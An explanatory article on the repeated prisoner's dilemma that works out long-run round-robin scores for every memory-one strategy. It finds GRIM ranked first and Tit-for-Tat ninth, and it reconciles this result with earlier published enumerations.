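# Is Tit-for-Tat the best simple strategy? Round-robin results for all memory-one strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

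## What is a memory-one strategy, and what was claimed for Tit-for-Tat?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players make this choice round after round, so each can react to the other's earlier choices.

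A player using Tit-for-Tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round of the repeated game, then copies the other player's last move. TFT became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments and TFT won both. Many people have since taken it to be the best simple strategy.

### The game and its payoffs

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) illustrates the dilemma with two industrial countries that have trade barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each is better off keeping its own, whatever the other does.

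In each round, a player gets T (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) when both cooperate, P (the punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Axelrod used T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, and these standard payoffs apply below unless stated otherwise.

| Own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
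|---|---|---|
| C | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| D | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, D earns 5 and C earns 3. Against a defector, D earns 1 and C earns 0. The other player can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Most authors also require 2R > T+S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Under the standard payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. With T=7, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the payoffs are still in the right order, but taking turns would earn 3.5. Some work drops the condition on purpose. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kretz, 2011) uses some payoffs that meet the condition and others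 that violate it.

Repetition alone does not make cooperation worthwhile. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other cannot respond later. Knowing that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument fails when the players cannot tell when the match will end. Axelrod gives each round w times the weight of the one before, where w is between 0 and 1, either because players care less about later payoffs or because the match may stop. A steady payoff of x per round is then worth x/(1−w) in total.

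When w = 0.9, two players who both use TFT always cooperate and score 30 points each. A player who always defects against TFT gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Compared with cooperating, the defector gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. Always defecting against TFT beats steady cooperation only if w is below 1/2. Alternating D and C, which earns 5 and 0 in turn, beats steady cooperation as long as w is below 2/3. Axelrod showed that once w reaches 2/3, no strategy does better against TFT than cooperating with it.

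### Strategies that look back one round

A strategy specifies a move for every situation that can arise in the match. Some programs in Axelrod's tournaments kept statistics on the opponent's whole record, but TFT uses only the last round. The obvious strategies to compare it with are therefore the other memory-one strategies, which have a fixed first move and then base each move only on both players' moves in the last round.

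A memory-one strategy has a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the last round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Each reply can be a probability of cooperating, and *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) writes such a strategy as a list of four probabilities, one for each outcome. If chance plays no part, the opening move and the four replies are each either C or D, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible strategies. *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) writes each of these as a string of five letters, and the codes below add a dash after the opening move.

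| Strategy | Code | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat (TFT) | C-CDCD | C | C | D | C | D |
| GRIM | C-CDDD | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | C-CDDC | C | C | D | D | C |
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | C-CCCC | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect (ALLD) | D-DDDD | D | D | D | D | D |

TFT repeats the opponent's last move, which is the second letter of each outcome, so it plays C after CC and DC, and D after CD and DD. GRIM cooperates only after CC. If the opponent defects once, the outcome is CD and GRIM replies with D. Every later outcome is then DC or DD, and GRIM replies to both with D, so it defects for the rest of the match.

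WSLS, which many authors call Pavlov, is easiest to read through the payoffs. After CC it has earned R and after DC it has earned T, both good results, so it repeats its move. After CD it has earned S and after DD it has earned P, so it switches. The same rule has a shorter form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*: cooperate if both players made the same move last time, defect if they made different ones. (That list writes the replies as ones and zeros, so TFT appears there as 1,0,1,0.)

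TFT, ALLC and ALLD ignore their own last move. Such strategies are called reactive. Their codes have the same letter after CC as after DC, and the same letter after CD as after DD. Eight of the 32 codes have this form. GRIM and WSLS are not reactive.

The code also shows which strategies are never the first to defect, which Axelrod called nice. A nice memory-one strategy must open with C and answer CC with C, while the other three letters are free. That leaves eight codes, but the four that also answer CD with C never defect, so they play exactly like ALLC. The distinct nice memory-one strategies are therefore ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS, and C-CDCC, which punishes a defection with one D and then cooperates on the next move, whatever the opponent did.

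ALLD also has four codes. A strategy that opens with D and answers both DC and DD with D never uses its replies to CC and CD, so D-CCDD, D-CDDD, D-DCDD and D-DDDD all behave the same way. Removing the three duplicates of ALLD and the three of ALLC leaves 26 distinct strategies.

As long as no move goes wrong by accident, a memory-one strategy is equivalent to a machine with two states, one in which it plays C and one in which it plays D. After each round, the machine stays in its state or switches, depending on the opponent's move. Because the state records the machine's own last move, its four transition rules are the four replies in the code, and its starting state is the first letter. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies a version of the game in which the players take turns, also counts 26 machines with one or two states.

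### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to send in programs for the repeated game and got 14 entries from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. He ran them as a round robin, a tournament in which every entry plays every other one. Each program also played a copy of itself and a program called RANDOM, which chose C or D with equal probability. A match lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated with each other scored 600 points each and two that always defected scored 200. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT, the simplest entry, which won with an average of 504 points per match. GRIM, entered under the name of the economist James Friedman, came seventh with 473.

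TFT won again in the second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Everyone who entered had Axelrod's analysis of the first. Only Rapoport submitted TFT, as he had before, although the rules allowed others to enter it too. To stop programs from defecting at a known end, Axelrod announced that each round would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that in practice he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. The average length was 151 rounds.

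Axelrod attributed TFT's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. The first three properties can be read from the code C-CDCD. Niceness is the C at the start and the C after CC. Retaliation is the D after CD. Forgiveness is the C after DC, which means TFT cooperates again once its opponent does. GRIM differs from TFT only in this letter, so comparing the two comes close to testing how much forgiveness helps. Clarity has no letter of its own; Axelrod meant that an opponent can quickly work out what TFT is doing and see that cooperating with it is in the opponent's interest.

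### A modest claim and a strong one

TFT had the highest average score in those two tournaments, and this result is well supported. Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code of the second tournament, and TFT won most of their 25,000 reruns. The stronger claim is that TFT is the best simple strategy for the repeated game, whoever the opponents are.

The strong claim still appears in print. In *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, Player says the tournaments show that TFT is the most successful strategy for this game. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, a psychology article, states that in the repeated game "TFT consistently beats other strategies".

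TFT never scores more than its opponent in a match. It defects only in the round after an opponent's defection, so it defects either as often as the opponent or one time fewer. Both players score the same in a round unless only one of them defects, in which case the defector gains T−S = 5 points on the other. TFT therefore finishes level or 5 points behind. In the match Axelrod prints between TFT and JOSS, a variant of TFT that occasionally adds a defection, the score is 236 to 241. TFT wins tournaments through matches in which both players score well, and whether it comes first depends on what the other entries earn.

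Critics have disputed the generalisation. The economists Martinez-Coll and Hirshleifer wrote in 1991 that "a rather astonishing claim has come to be widely accepted", namely that TFT is a best strategy in general and not only in the environment Axelrod simulated. The game theorist Ken Binmore quotes them with approval in his review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod's sequel, and objects that TFT's success does not survive changes in the starting set of strategies. In *Prisoner's Dilemma Revisited*, Ferguson (2024) retracts the strong claim, which he had repeated himself. He could not reproduce it, and concluded that the outcome depends heavily on which strategies are playing.

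Axelrod's position lies between the two claims. *The Evolution of Cooperation* warns against the "facile belief" that an eye for an eye must be the best strategy, and it names three rules that would have won the first tournament had anyone entered them. Axelrod claimed instead that TFT is robust, meaning that it does very well across a wide range of environments. He applied the same standard in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), where a computer evolved new strategies against eight fixed opponents chosen to represent the second tournament. In 11 of 40 runs, the typical evolved strategy did substantially better than TFT by defecting on the first move. Axelrod still declined to call these strategies better than TFT because he guessed, reasonably, that they would do poorly in other fields.

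### Why no strategy is best against everyone

Axelrod gives a short proof that no strategy is best against every opponent, as do Mathieu and Delahaye. ALLD always defects, so the best reply to it is D in every round, which earns 200 points in a 200-round match. Opening with C loses one of those points. Against GRIM, which defects forever once its opponent has defected, opening with D earns 5 points and then at most 1 in each of the remaining 199 rounds, for a total of at most 204, while steady cooperation earns 600. The best first move is therefore D against ALLD and C against GRIM, but a player must choose it before seeing anything the opponent does.

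The proof works only if future rounds carry enough weight. If w is below 1/2, defecting at once is the best reply to GRIM as well as to ALLD, so the proof fails.

The argument also depends on the first round counting. Endless matches are often scored by the long-run average payoff per round, which a single lost point doesn't change. Under that measure, GRIM does as well as any strategy can against both ALLD and GRIM, averaging 1 against ALLD and 3 against another GRIM. The conclusion still holds, but proving it requires a different pair of opponents, ALLC and GRIM. The best reply to ALLC is to always defect, which averages 5, while the best reply to GRIM is to always cooperate, which averages 3. The two opponents make identical moves until the player defects, so the player can only tell them apart by defecting. If the opponent is GRIM, it then defects for the rest of the match, and the player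 can average no more than 1.

A strategy can be "best" only for a given field, the set of strategies that meet, and a given measure. Changing the measure can reverse a ranking. TFT came first on points in the first tournament, but Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, counted how many opponents each program outscored, and TFT came last of 15 with none. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered TFT.) ALLD, however, can never lose a match, since no opponent can exploit it. Axelrod ranked strategies by points, and the case for TFT has always rested on that measure.

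Axelrod's field consisted of the strategies people chose to submit. Kretz, like Mathieu and Delahaye, avoids this selection by entering every strategy with a given memory length, which for a memory of one round means all 32 codes. Some of these codes describe the same strategy, so there is still a small decision about whether to keep duplicates. ALLC and ALLD each appear four times among the 32 codes but only once among the 26 distinct strategies. Mathieu and Delahaye kept the duplicates, arguing that they make very little difference to the results.

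## How are two memory-one strategies scored against each other?

The round robin scores each ordered pair of strategies by the average payoff per round that the first earns against the second. When both strategies are deterministic, the score is simple enough to calculate by hand, because the match soon starts to repeat.

### Four possible states

The four possible outcomes of a round, CC, CD, DC and DD, are the states of a match. A round that is CD for one player is DC for the other. When both players use memory-one strategies, the state of one round determines the state of the next.

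For example, WSLS (C-CDDC) can be matched against D-CDCD, a version of TFT that opens with D. Round 1 is CD, with WSLS's move written first. WSLS answers CD with D while its opponent copies the C, so round 2 is DC. WSLS answers DC with D while its opponent copies the D, so round 3 is DD. WSLS answers DD with C while its opponent copies the D, so round 4 is CD, the same as round 1. Each move depends only on the previous round, so the match repeats CD, DC and DD forever. WSLS earns 0, 5 and 1 in those rounds, and its opponent earns 5, 0 and 1, so both average 2.

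Every match between two such strategies ends in a cycle of this kind. There are only four states, so at least one comes up twice in the first five rounds, and whatever followed it the first time follows it again. The cycle is at most four rounds long and starts no later than the fourth round.

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) describes matches between machines with any finite number of states in the same way. The two machines play an introductory part and then repeat a cycle, and each player's payoff is the average over the cycle. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) gives the general limit: a machine with k states and a machine with m states enter a cycle of at most k × m rounds. A memory-one strategy without randomness needs at most two states, so two such strategies enter a cycle of at most four rounds.

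### The long-run average

A player's long-run average is the limit, as n grows, of their total payoff after n rounds divided by n. The rounds before the cycle contribute at most 15 points under the standard payoffs, so their effect on the average is at most 15/n, which shrinks to zero. The long-run average therefore equals the mean payoff over one full cycle.

It often helps to keep the states and the payoffs apart. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, describe the outcome of a match by four shares, one for each state, which add up to 1. If v(CC) is the share of rounds in the cycle that are CC, and so on, the player's long-run average is

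R·v(CC) + S·v(CD) + T·v(DC) + P·v(DD).

The shares depend only on the two strategies, so the match doesn't need to be replayed when T, R, P or S changes. The same shares go into the formula with the new payoffs.

Axelrod's weights lead to the same number when the future counts for almost as much as the present. With them, TFT earns 0 + w + w² + … = w/(1−w) against ALLD. Multiplying this total by 1−w gives a payoff per round of w. As w approaches 1, this payoff approaches 1, which is what TFT earns in every round of the cycle against ALLD.

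Kim, Roh and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Motifs of Strategies in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, discard the opening rounds and average the payoffs over the next 12, which is enough because 12 is a multiple of every possible cycle length.

The first move can affect the players' scores permanently. If two players both copy each other's last move, they stay at CC if they start there and at DD if they start there. If one opens with C and the other with D, they swap moves every round. These three starts give long-run average scores of 3, 1 and 2.5. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) state in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that when two strategies have more than one possible repeating loop of moves, the first moves decide which one the players end up in.

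*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) leaves out every strategy that cooperates with probability exactly 0 or 1, so that the first round has no effect on long-run payoffs. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes TFT. In the matches below, players follow their codes exactly, and the opening move is part of the strategy.

### Three matches, move by move

TFT and D-CDCD differ only in the first letter. Mathieu and Delahaye call D-CDCD "mistrust", and others call it suspicious TFT.

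| Round | TFT | Suspicious copycat | TFT earns | Copycat earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |

The cycle has two rounds, and each player averages (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 points per round. After the D in round 1, each defection is a punishment for the one before it, so the alternation never stops. That single D lowers both players' averages by half a point compared with steady cooperation.

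**TFT against C-DCDC.** C-DCDC opens with C, then plays the opposite of the opponent's last move. Yi and colleagues call this rule anti-TFT, and Kim and colleagues call the strategy the "tree frog". The name used here is "Contrarian".

| Round | TFT | Contrarian | TFT earns | Contrarian earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
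| 5 | C | C | 3 | 3 |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle has four rounds. Each player passes through each of the four states once per cycle and averages (3 + 0 + 1 + 5)/4 = 2.25. A contrarian that opens with D enters the same cycle at round 2 of the table, so the average is again 2.25.

When GRIM plays C-CCCC, both strategies open with C and answer CC with C. The cycle is a single round, CC, and each player averages 3. GRIM never uses its last three letters, so TFT or WSLS would play the same match against C-CCCC.

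GRIM uses its other letters against C-DDCC, which alternates between C and D whatever the opponent does. Kim and colleagues use a match of this type to show what happens before a cycle starts. From GRIM's side, the first four states are CC, CD, DC and DD, after which DC and DD keep alternating. GRIM averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 over the cycle, and its opponent averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In a match of 200 rounds, the length Axelrod used in his first tournament, GRIM would earn 3 + 0 + 99 × 6 = 597 points, or 2.985 per round, which is close to the long-run average but not equal to it.

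### A complete tournament of eight

The eight reactive strategies are the smallest complete field in which TFT can compete. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* counts only four because it leaves out the first move. Here each of those four rules appears twice, once for each possible first move.

| Rule after round 1 | Opens with C | Opens with D |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | C-DDDD | D-DDDD (ALLD) |
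| Always cooperate | C-CCCC (ALLC) | D-CCCC |
| Copy the opponent's last move | C-CDCD (TFT) | D-CDCD (suspicious copycat) |
| Do the opposite of the opponent's last move | C-DCDC (contrarian) | D-DCDC (contrarian) |

Each strategy plays all eight, including a copy of itself, which makes 36 different matches. In 29 of them, the players settle into one state. The other seven need averaging: TFT against the suspicious copycat, each contrarian against its own copy, and the four matches between a copier and a contrarian.

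The table below gives long-run average scores at the standard payoffs. Each entry is the row strategy's score against the column strategy.

| | ALLD | C-DDDD | D-DCDC | TFT | C-DCDC | D-CDCD | ALLC | D-CCCC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | **3.00** |
| C-DDDD | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | **3.00** |
| D-DCDC | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 5 | 5 | **2.69** |
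| TFT | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | **2.25** |
| C-DCDC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 5 | 5 | **2.06** |
| D-CDCD | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3 | 3 | **2.00** |
| ALLC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **1.50** |
| D-CCCC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **1.50** |

ALLD ties for first with the strategy that cooperates once and then always defects. Four of the eight opponents end up always cooperating with a permanent defector. ALLC and D-CCCC do so because they ignore what the opponent does, and the two contrarians do so because they answer D with C. ALLD earns 5 from each of these four and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 24 and an average of 3.

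The D-opening contrarian comes third. It loses every round of the cycle against the two permanent defectors, but it exploits ALLC, D-CCCC and the other contrarian. When the two contrarians meet, the D-opener responds to C by playing D again, and the C-opener responds to D by playing C again. This repeats every round, so the D-opener gets 5 points per round and the C-opener gets 0. Against its own copy, a contrarian alternates between CC and DD and averages 2 points per round.

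TFT comes fourth. It never averages more than 3 points per round against any opponent, because it never defects for long on a player who keeps cooperating. It finishes a match at most 5 points behind its opponent, which makes no difference to a long-run average, so both players get the same score and the TFT row of the table is identical to the TFT column. The suspicious copycat's row and column are also identical.

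Whether opening with D helps depends on the rule that follows. It raises the contrarian's average from 2.06 to 2.69 but lowers the copier's from 2.25 to 2.00. Against TFT, the suspicious copycat averages 2.5, while another TFT would get 3. When two suspicious copycats meet, both defect every round and average 1, while TFT gets 2.5 against the same opponent. For the two unconditional rules, the opening move doesn't change any long-run average.

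### Where Tit-for-Tat stands in this field

The 64 payoffs in the table add up to 144, so the field's average is 144/64 = 2.25. TFT also scores 2.25, which makes it exactly average in the smallest complete field that includes it.

TFT's score matches the field average exactly, which is partly a coincidence of the payoffs. Across all 64 entries, each of the four states accounts for a quarter of the play, so the field average is always (T + R + P + S)/4. TFT beats this average when 3R + P is greater than 2(T + S), and under the standard payoffs both sides equal 10. A slightly higher R would put TFT above the average, but R would have to be close to T for TFT to lead the table.

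The scores also depend on whether strategies play copies of themselves. TFT earns 3 against a copy of itself, while ALLD earns 1. Without self-play, the field's average is 128/56, or about 2.29, and TFT drops below it to 15/7, or about 2.14, level with the suspicious copycat. ALLD and C-DDDD rise to 23/7, or about 3.29. Including self-play therefore helps TFT, but not enough to bring it near the top.

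### Checking the table against published results

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) lists the long-run payoffs among ALLD, TFT and ALLC at the same values of T, R, P and S. These payoffs cover nine of the 64 entries in the table above, and all nine agree. *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu, 1998) also includes these eight strategies, but it ranks them by simulated evolution, so its ranking can't be used to check the averages.

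The winner can be checked against a larger study by Kretz, who ran these eight strategies against each other by computer for 1,000 rounds and totaled the points after each round. At the standard payoffs, ALLD alone has the highest total from round 4 onwards when strategies also play their own copies. It also has the highest total without self-play.

Kretz reports one winner and the table shows two because Kretz counted total points, while the table leaves out the opening rounds. In every round, ALLD meets four opponents who play C and four who play D, so it scores 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24 points across its eight matches. In round 1, C-DDDD also meets four opponents who play C and four who play D, but it plays C and scores only 4 × 3 = 12. From round 2 on, it also scores 24 per round. The gap therefore stays at 12 points however long the matches last. Over 200 rounds, ALLD totals 4,800 points and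 C-DDDD totals 4,788.

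## Which strategy scores highest when all memory-one strategies meet?

At the standard payoffs, GRIM scores highest when every distinct memory-one strategy enters once, with a long-run average of 3.23 points per round. TFT comes ninth of 26, with 2.43. If all 32 codes enter instead, ALLD ties GRIM on long-run average and scores slightly more in matches of any fixed length.

### The size of the field

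The 32 codes describe only 26 distinct strategies, because ALLC and ALLD have four codes each.

Sequence *A129622* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives 26 as a count of machines, as defined in computer science, that read a string made up of two symbols and either accept or reject it. Two of these machines have one state, and the other 24 need two. A strategy is a machine of this kind if the string is the opponent's past moves and "accept" means "cooperate".

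The mix of opponents a strategy meets depends on whether the round robin includes all 32 codes or only the 26 strategies. With all 32 codes, eight of its 32 matches are against ALLC or ALLD, compared with only two of 26 when the round robin uses the 26 strategies.

### Always defect and GRIM against all 32 codes

ALLD always defects, so after the first round an opposing strategy uses only its replies to CD and DD, where its own move is written first. These two replies divide the 32 codes into four groups of eight.

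| Reply to CD | Reply to DD | What the opponent ends up doing | ALLD earns from the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | Always cooperates | 8T |
| D | D | Always defects | 8P |
| D | C | Alternates between C and D | 4T + 4P |
| C | D | Repeats its opening move forever | 4T + 4P |

ALLD therefore earns 16T + 16P in total. At the standard payoffs that is 96, an average of 3.00 over the 32 matches.

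Eight of GRIM's opponents open with C and answer CC with C, so GRIM cooperates with them forever and earns R from each. The other 24 defect in round 1 or round 2, and GRIM then defects for the rest of the match. After that they face only D, as ALLD's opponents do. The four pairs of replies in the table are equally common among these 24, so in the long run half of their moves are C and half are D. GRIM earns 12T + 12P from them, and its total is 8R + 12T + 12P, which also comes to 96 at the standard payoffs.

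ALLD and GRIM tie only because of the particular payoffs used. ALLD's total exceeds GRIM's by 4T + 4P − 8R, which is zero when T + P = 2R, as it is here with T = 5, P = 1 and R = 3.

The long-run average leaves out the opening rounds, which favour ALLD. In round 1, GRIM cooperates with all 32 opponents, half of which defect, and scores 48 points to ALLD's 96. In round 2, it scores 72 to ALLD's 96. From round 3 on, both score 96 points per round, so ALLD stays 72 points ahead however long the matches last.

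### Tit-for-Tat against all 32 codes

TFT always copies the opponent's previous move, so the opponent is in effect reacting to its own past moves. Working through the 32 codes gives six kinds of ending.

| Opponents | States in the cycle (TFT's move first) | TFT's average per match |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | CC | R = 3 |
| 6 | DD | P = 1 |
| 6 | CD, DC | (S+T)/2 = 2.5 |
| 4 | CC, CD, DC | (R+S+T)/3 = 2.67 |
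| 3 | CD, DD, DC | (S+T+P)/3 = 2 |
| 2 | CC, CD, DD, DC | (R+S+T+P)/4 = 2.25 |

Of the 11 opponents that end in steady cooperation with TFT, eight are never the first to defect. The other three open with D. One of them, D-CCDC, defects in the first two rounds, and TFT defects in response in rounds 2 and 3. D-CCDC cooperates in round 3 because it answers DD with C, and again in round 4 because it answers CD with C. TFT cooperates from round 4 on.

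The six that end in mutual defection are the four ALLD codes, C-DDDD and C-DCDD.

Adding up the rows gives TFT a total of

11R + 6P + 3(S+T) + 4(R+S+T)/3 + (S+T+P) + (R+S+T+P)/2,

which is 75.17 at the standard payoffs, or 2.35 per match.

### From 32 codes to 26 strategies

Without the duplicates, every strategy plays three fewer matches against ALLC and three fewer against ALLD. ALLD's total score falls by 3T + 3P, while GRIM's and TFT's each fall by 3R + 3P. The table gives the reductions for three other strategies. One of them, D-DDDC, opens with D and cooperates only in the round after mutual defection.

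| Strategy | Total over 32 codes | At standard payoffs | Lost with the duplicates | Total over 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 8R + 12T + 12P | 96 | 12 | 84 |
| D-DDDC | 12T + 4(R+T+P)/3 + 3(R+P) + 4(S+T+P)/3 + 3(S+P) | 95 | 16.5 | 78.5 |
| ALLD | 16T + 16P | 96 | 18 | 78 |
| WSLS | 11R + 6T + 4(R+S+P)/3 + 3(S+P) + (S+T+P) + (R+S+T+P)/2 | 81.83 | 10.5 | 71.33 |
| TFT | as above | 75.17 | 12 | 63.17 |
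| ALLC | 16R + 16S | 48 | 9 | 39 |

The same method works for the remaining 20 strategies. Here are all 26, ranked by each one's long-run average score against the full set, including a copy of itself, at the standard payoffs.

| Rank | Code | Name | Average over 26 | Average over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-CDDD | GRIM | **3.23** | 3.00 |
| 2 | D-DDDC | | **3.02** | 2.97 |
| 3= | D-DDDD | ALLD | **3.00** | 3.00 |
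| 3= | C-DDDD | | **3.00** | 3.00 |
| 5 | D-CDDC | WSLS opening with D | **2.92** | 2.89 |
| 6 | D-DCDC | Contrarian opening with D | **2.79** | 2.73 |
| 7 | C-CDDC | WSLS | **2.74** | 2.56 |
| 8 | C-DDDC | | **2.73** | 2.73 |
| 9 | C-CDCD | TFT | **2.43** | 2.35 |
| 10 | D-CCDC | | **2.35** | 2.38 |
| 11 | C-DDCD | | **2.33** | 2.36 |
| 12 | C-CDCC | | **2.29** | 2.19 |
| 13= | C-DDCC | Alternator | **2.25** | 2.25 |
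| 13= | D-DDCC | Alternator opening with D | **2.25** | 2.25 |
| 15 | C-DCDD | | **2.19** | 2.25 |
| 16 | D-CDCC | | **2.17** | 2.09 |
| 17 | D-DDCD | | **2.15** | 2.22 |
| 18 | D-CDCD | Suspicious copycat | **2.02** | 2.02 |
| 19 | D-DCCC | | **1.77** | 1.81 |
| 20 | C-DCDC | Contrarian | **1.76** | 1.90 |
| 21 | D-DCCD | | **1.71** | 1.86 |
| 22 | C-DCCD | | **1.62** | 1.69 |
| 23 | C-DCCC | | **1.54** | 1.63 |
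| 24= | C-CCCC | ALLC | **1.50** | 1.50 |
| 24= | D-CCCC | | **1.50** | 1.50 |
| 26 | D-CCCD | | **1.23** | 1.38 |

The 26 totals add up to 1,521, an average of 2.25 per match, which is the same as among the eight reactive strategies. TFT scored exactly the average in that smaller group but is 0.18 above it here, and GRIM is 0.98 above it.

Eight strategies finish ahead of TFT, and only GRIM and WSLS among them are nice. The other six either open with D or answer mutual cooperation with D. Niceness alone does not ensure a high rank, since the five nice strategies come 1st, 7th, 9th, 12th and joint 24th. Their ranks depend on how they treat an opponent that has defected. GRIM differs from TFT only in its reply to DC, and it scores 0.80 more points per round in this field.

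Without self-play, GRIM still scores highest with an average of 3.24. ALLD averages 3.08, and TFT is still ninth with 2.41.

GRIM gives up points in the opening rounds here too, so its total score doesn't pass ALLD's until round 12.

### Why duplicates matter to GRIM and not to ALLD

Adding one ALLC and one ALLD to the field raises a strategy's average score if it earns more against that pair than it usually does, and lowers it if it earns less. ALLD earns 5 from ALLC and 1 from another ALLD, an average of 3. Its average against the rest of the field is also 3, so its score stays at 3.00 however many pairs are added. GRIM earns 3 from ALLC and 1 from ALLD, an average of 2, which is well below its usual score, so each added pair lowers its average.

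GRIM would still score higher than ALLD with one or two extra pairs, but the 32 codes contain three, so the two strategies tie.

TFT also earns 2 from each pair, so duplicates hurt it as well. When all 32 codes enter, TFT ranks 14th, and two strategies that score below it among the 26, D-CCDC and C-DDCD, score above it.

The list of 26 is the better field for comparing strategies, because there is no reason to give ALLD four places and GRIM one. Weighting the 26 equally is also a choice, though, and nothing in the game favors it over other weightings.

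### What the published enumerations found

Kretz entered all 32 codes, with duplicates, and let each pair play 10,000 rounds. He ran the tournament both with and without self-play and scored the same matches under 17 sets of payoffs. At the standard payoffs, the four ALLD codes shared first place. GRIM came first under four other sets. By the totals derived above, GRIM outscores ALLD in the long run with self-play when 2R is greater than T + P, and the four sets where GRIM came first are the only ones of the 17 that meet this condition.

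Mathieu and Delahaye also kept the duplicates in their experiment with the 32 codes. Each strategy played 1,000 rounds against every other and against itself at the standard payoffs. ALLD won the round robin but did not keep its lead in the evolutionary version. By the calculation above, ALLD scored 96,000 points and GRIM 95,928, and the 72-point difference comes entirely from the first two rounds.

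They argue that duplicates make little difference. This is fair for the scores, since no average in the table moves by more than 0.23, but not for the winner. GRIM and ALLD score within a tenth of a percent of each other, so a small change in the field can decide which comes out ahead. Without the duplicates, GRIM would beat ALLD by 5,931 points over the same 1,000 rounds. Keeping the duplicates is also practical, they note, because removing them becomes almost impossible in larger classes of strategies. Kretz, who tested strategies with a longer memory, left them in partly because removing them could have introduced errors into his program.

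Ferguson reported TFT in ninth place of 26, which is its place in the table above.

In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Stephen Wolfram played every distinct machine with up to two states against every other. GRIM came first, with a long-run average of about −0.86, and TFT was "quite far down" the ranking. Wolfram writes that he had always been suspicious of Axelrod's result because Axelrod had looked only at programs that people happened to submit. He believed his was the first systematic enumeration of this kind, but Kretz had already done one, as had Mathieu and Delahaye.

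Wolfram deliberately left out equivalent machines because he was interested in strategies rather than the machines themselves. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Kretz kept the duplicates, as did Mathieu and Delahaye, and both studies found ALLD on top at the standard payoffs, while Wolfram found GRIM on top.

One discrepancy remains. Wolfram counts 22 distinct machines, not 26, and his text doesn't say which four are missing. The likeliest explanation is that he treats two machines as the same if they differ only in their first move. Among the 26 there are four such pairs, all of them reactive:

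- TFT and the suspicious copycat
- the two contrarians
- ALLC and D-CCCC
- ALLD and C-DDDD

Counting each pair once leaves 22.

The same rule also fits Wolfram's count of 956 for machines with up to three states. The OEIS sequence gives 1,054 distinct machines, and 98 pairs of these differ only in the first move, so counting each pair once leaves 956.

Wolfram's scores fit too. His averages are negative, as they would be if payoffs were years in prison, and they agree with T=0, R=−1, P=−2 and S=−3. ALLD then averages (T+P)/2 = −1, the constant score he gives for one of his machines. If he kept TFT, ALLC and ALLD from their pairs, GRIM's total is 5R + 10T + 7P = −19, and −19/22 is −0.86. All this is inferred from his numbers, and he does not state it.

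Merging those pairs is hard to justify for a tournament, because the first move can change the long-run scores, as it does for TFT and the suspicious copycat. But GRIM still wins with these 22 machines and the standard payoffs, averaging 72/22, or 3.27, and ALLD again gets exactly 3.00.

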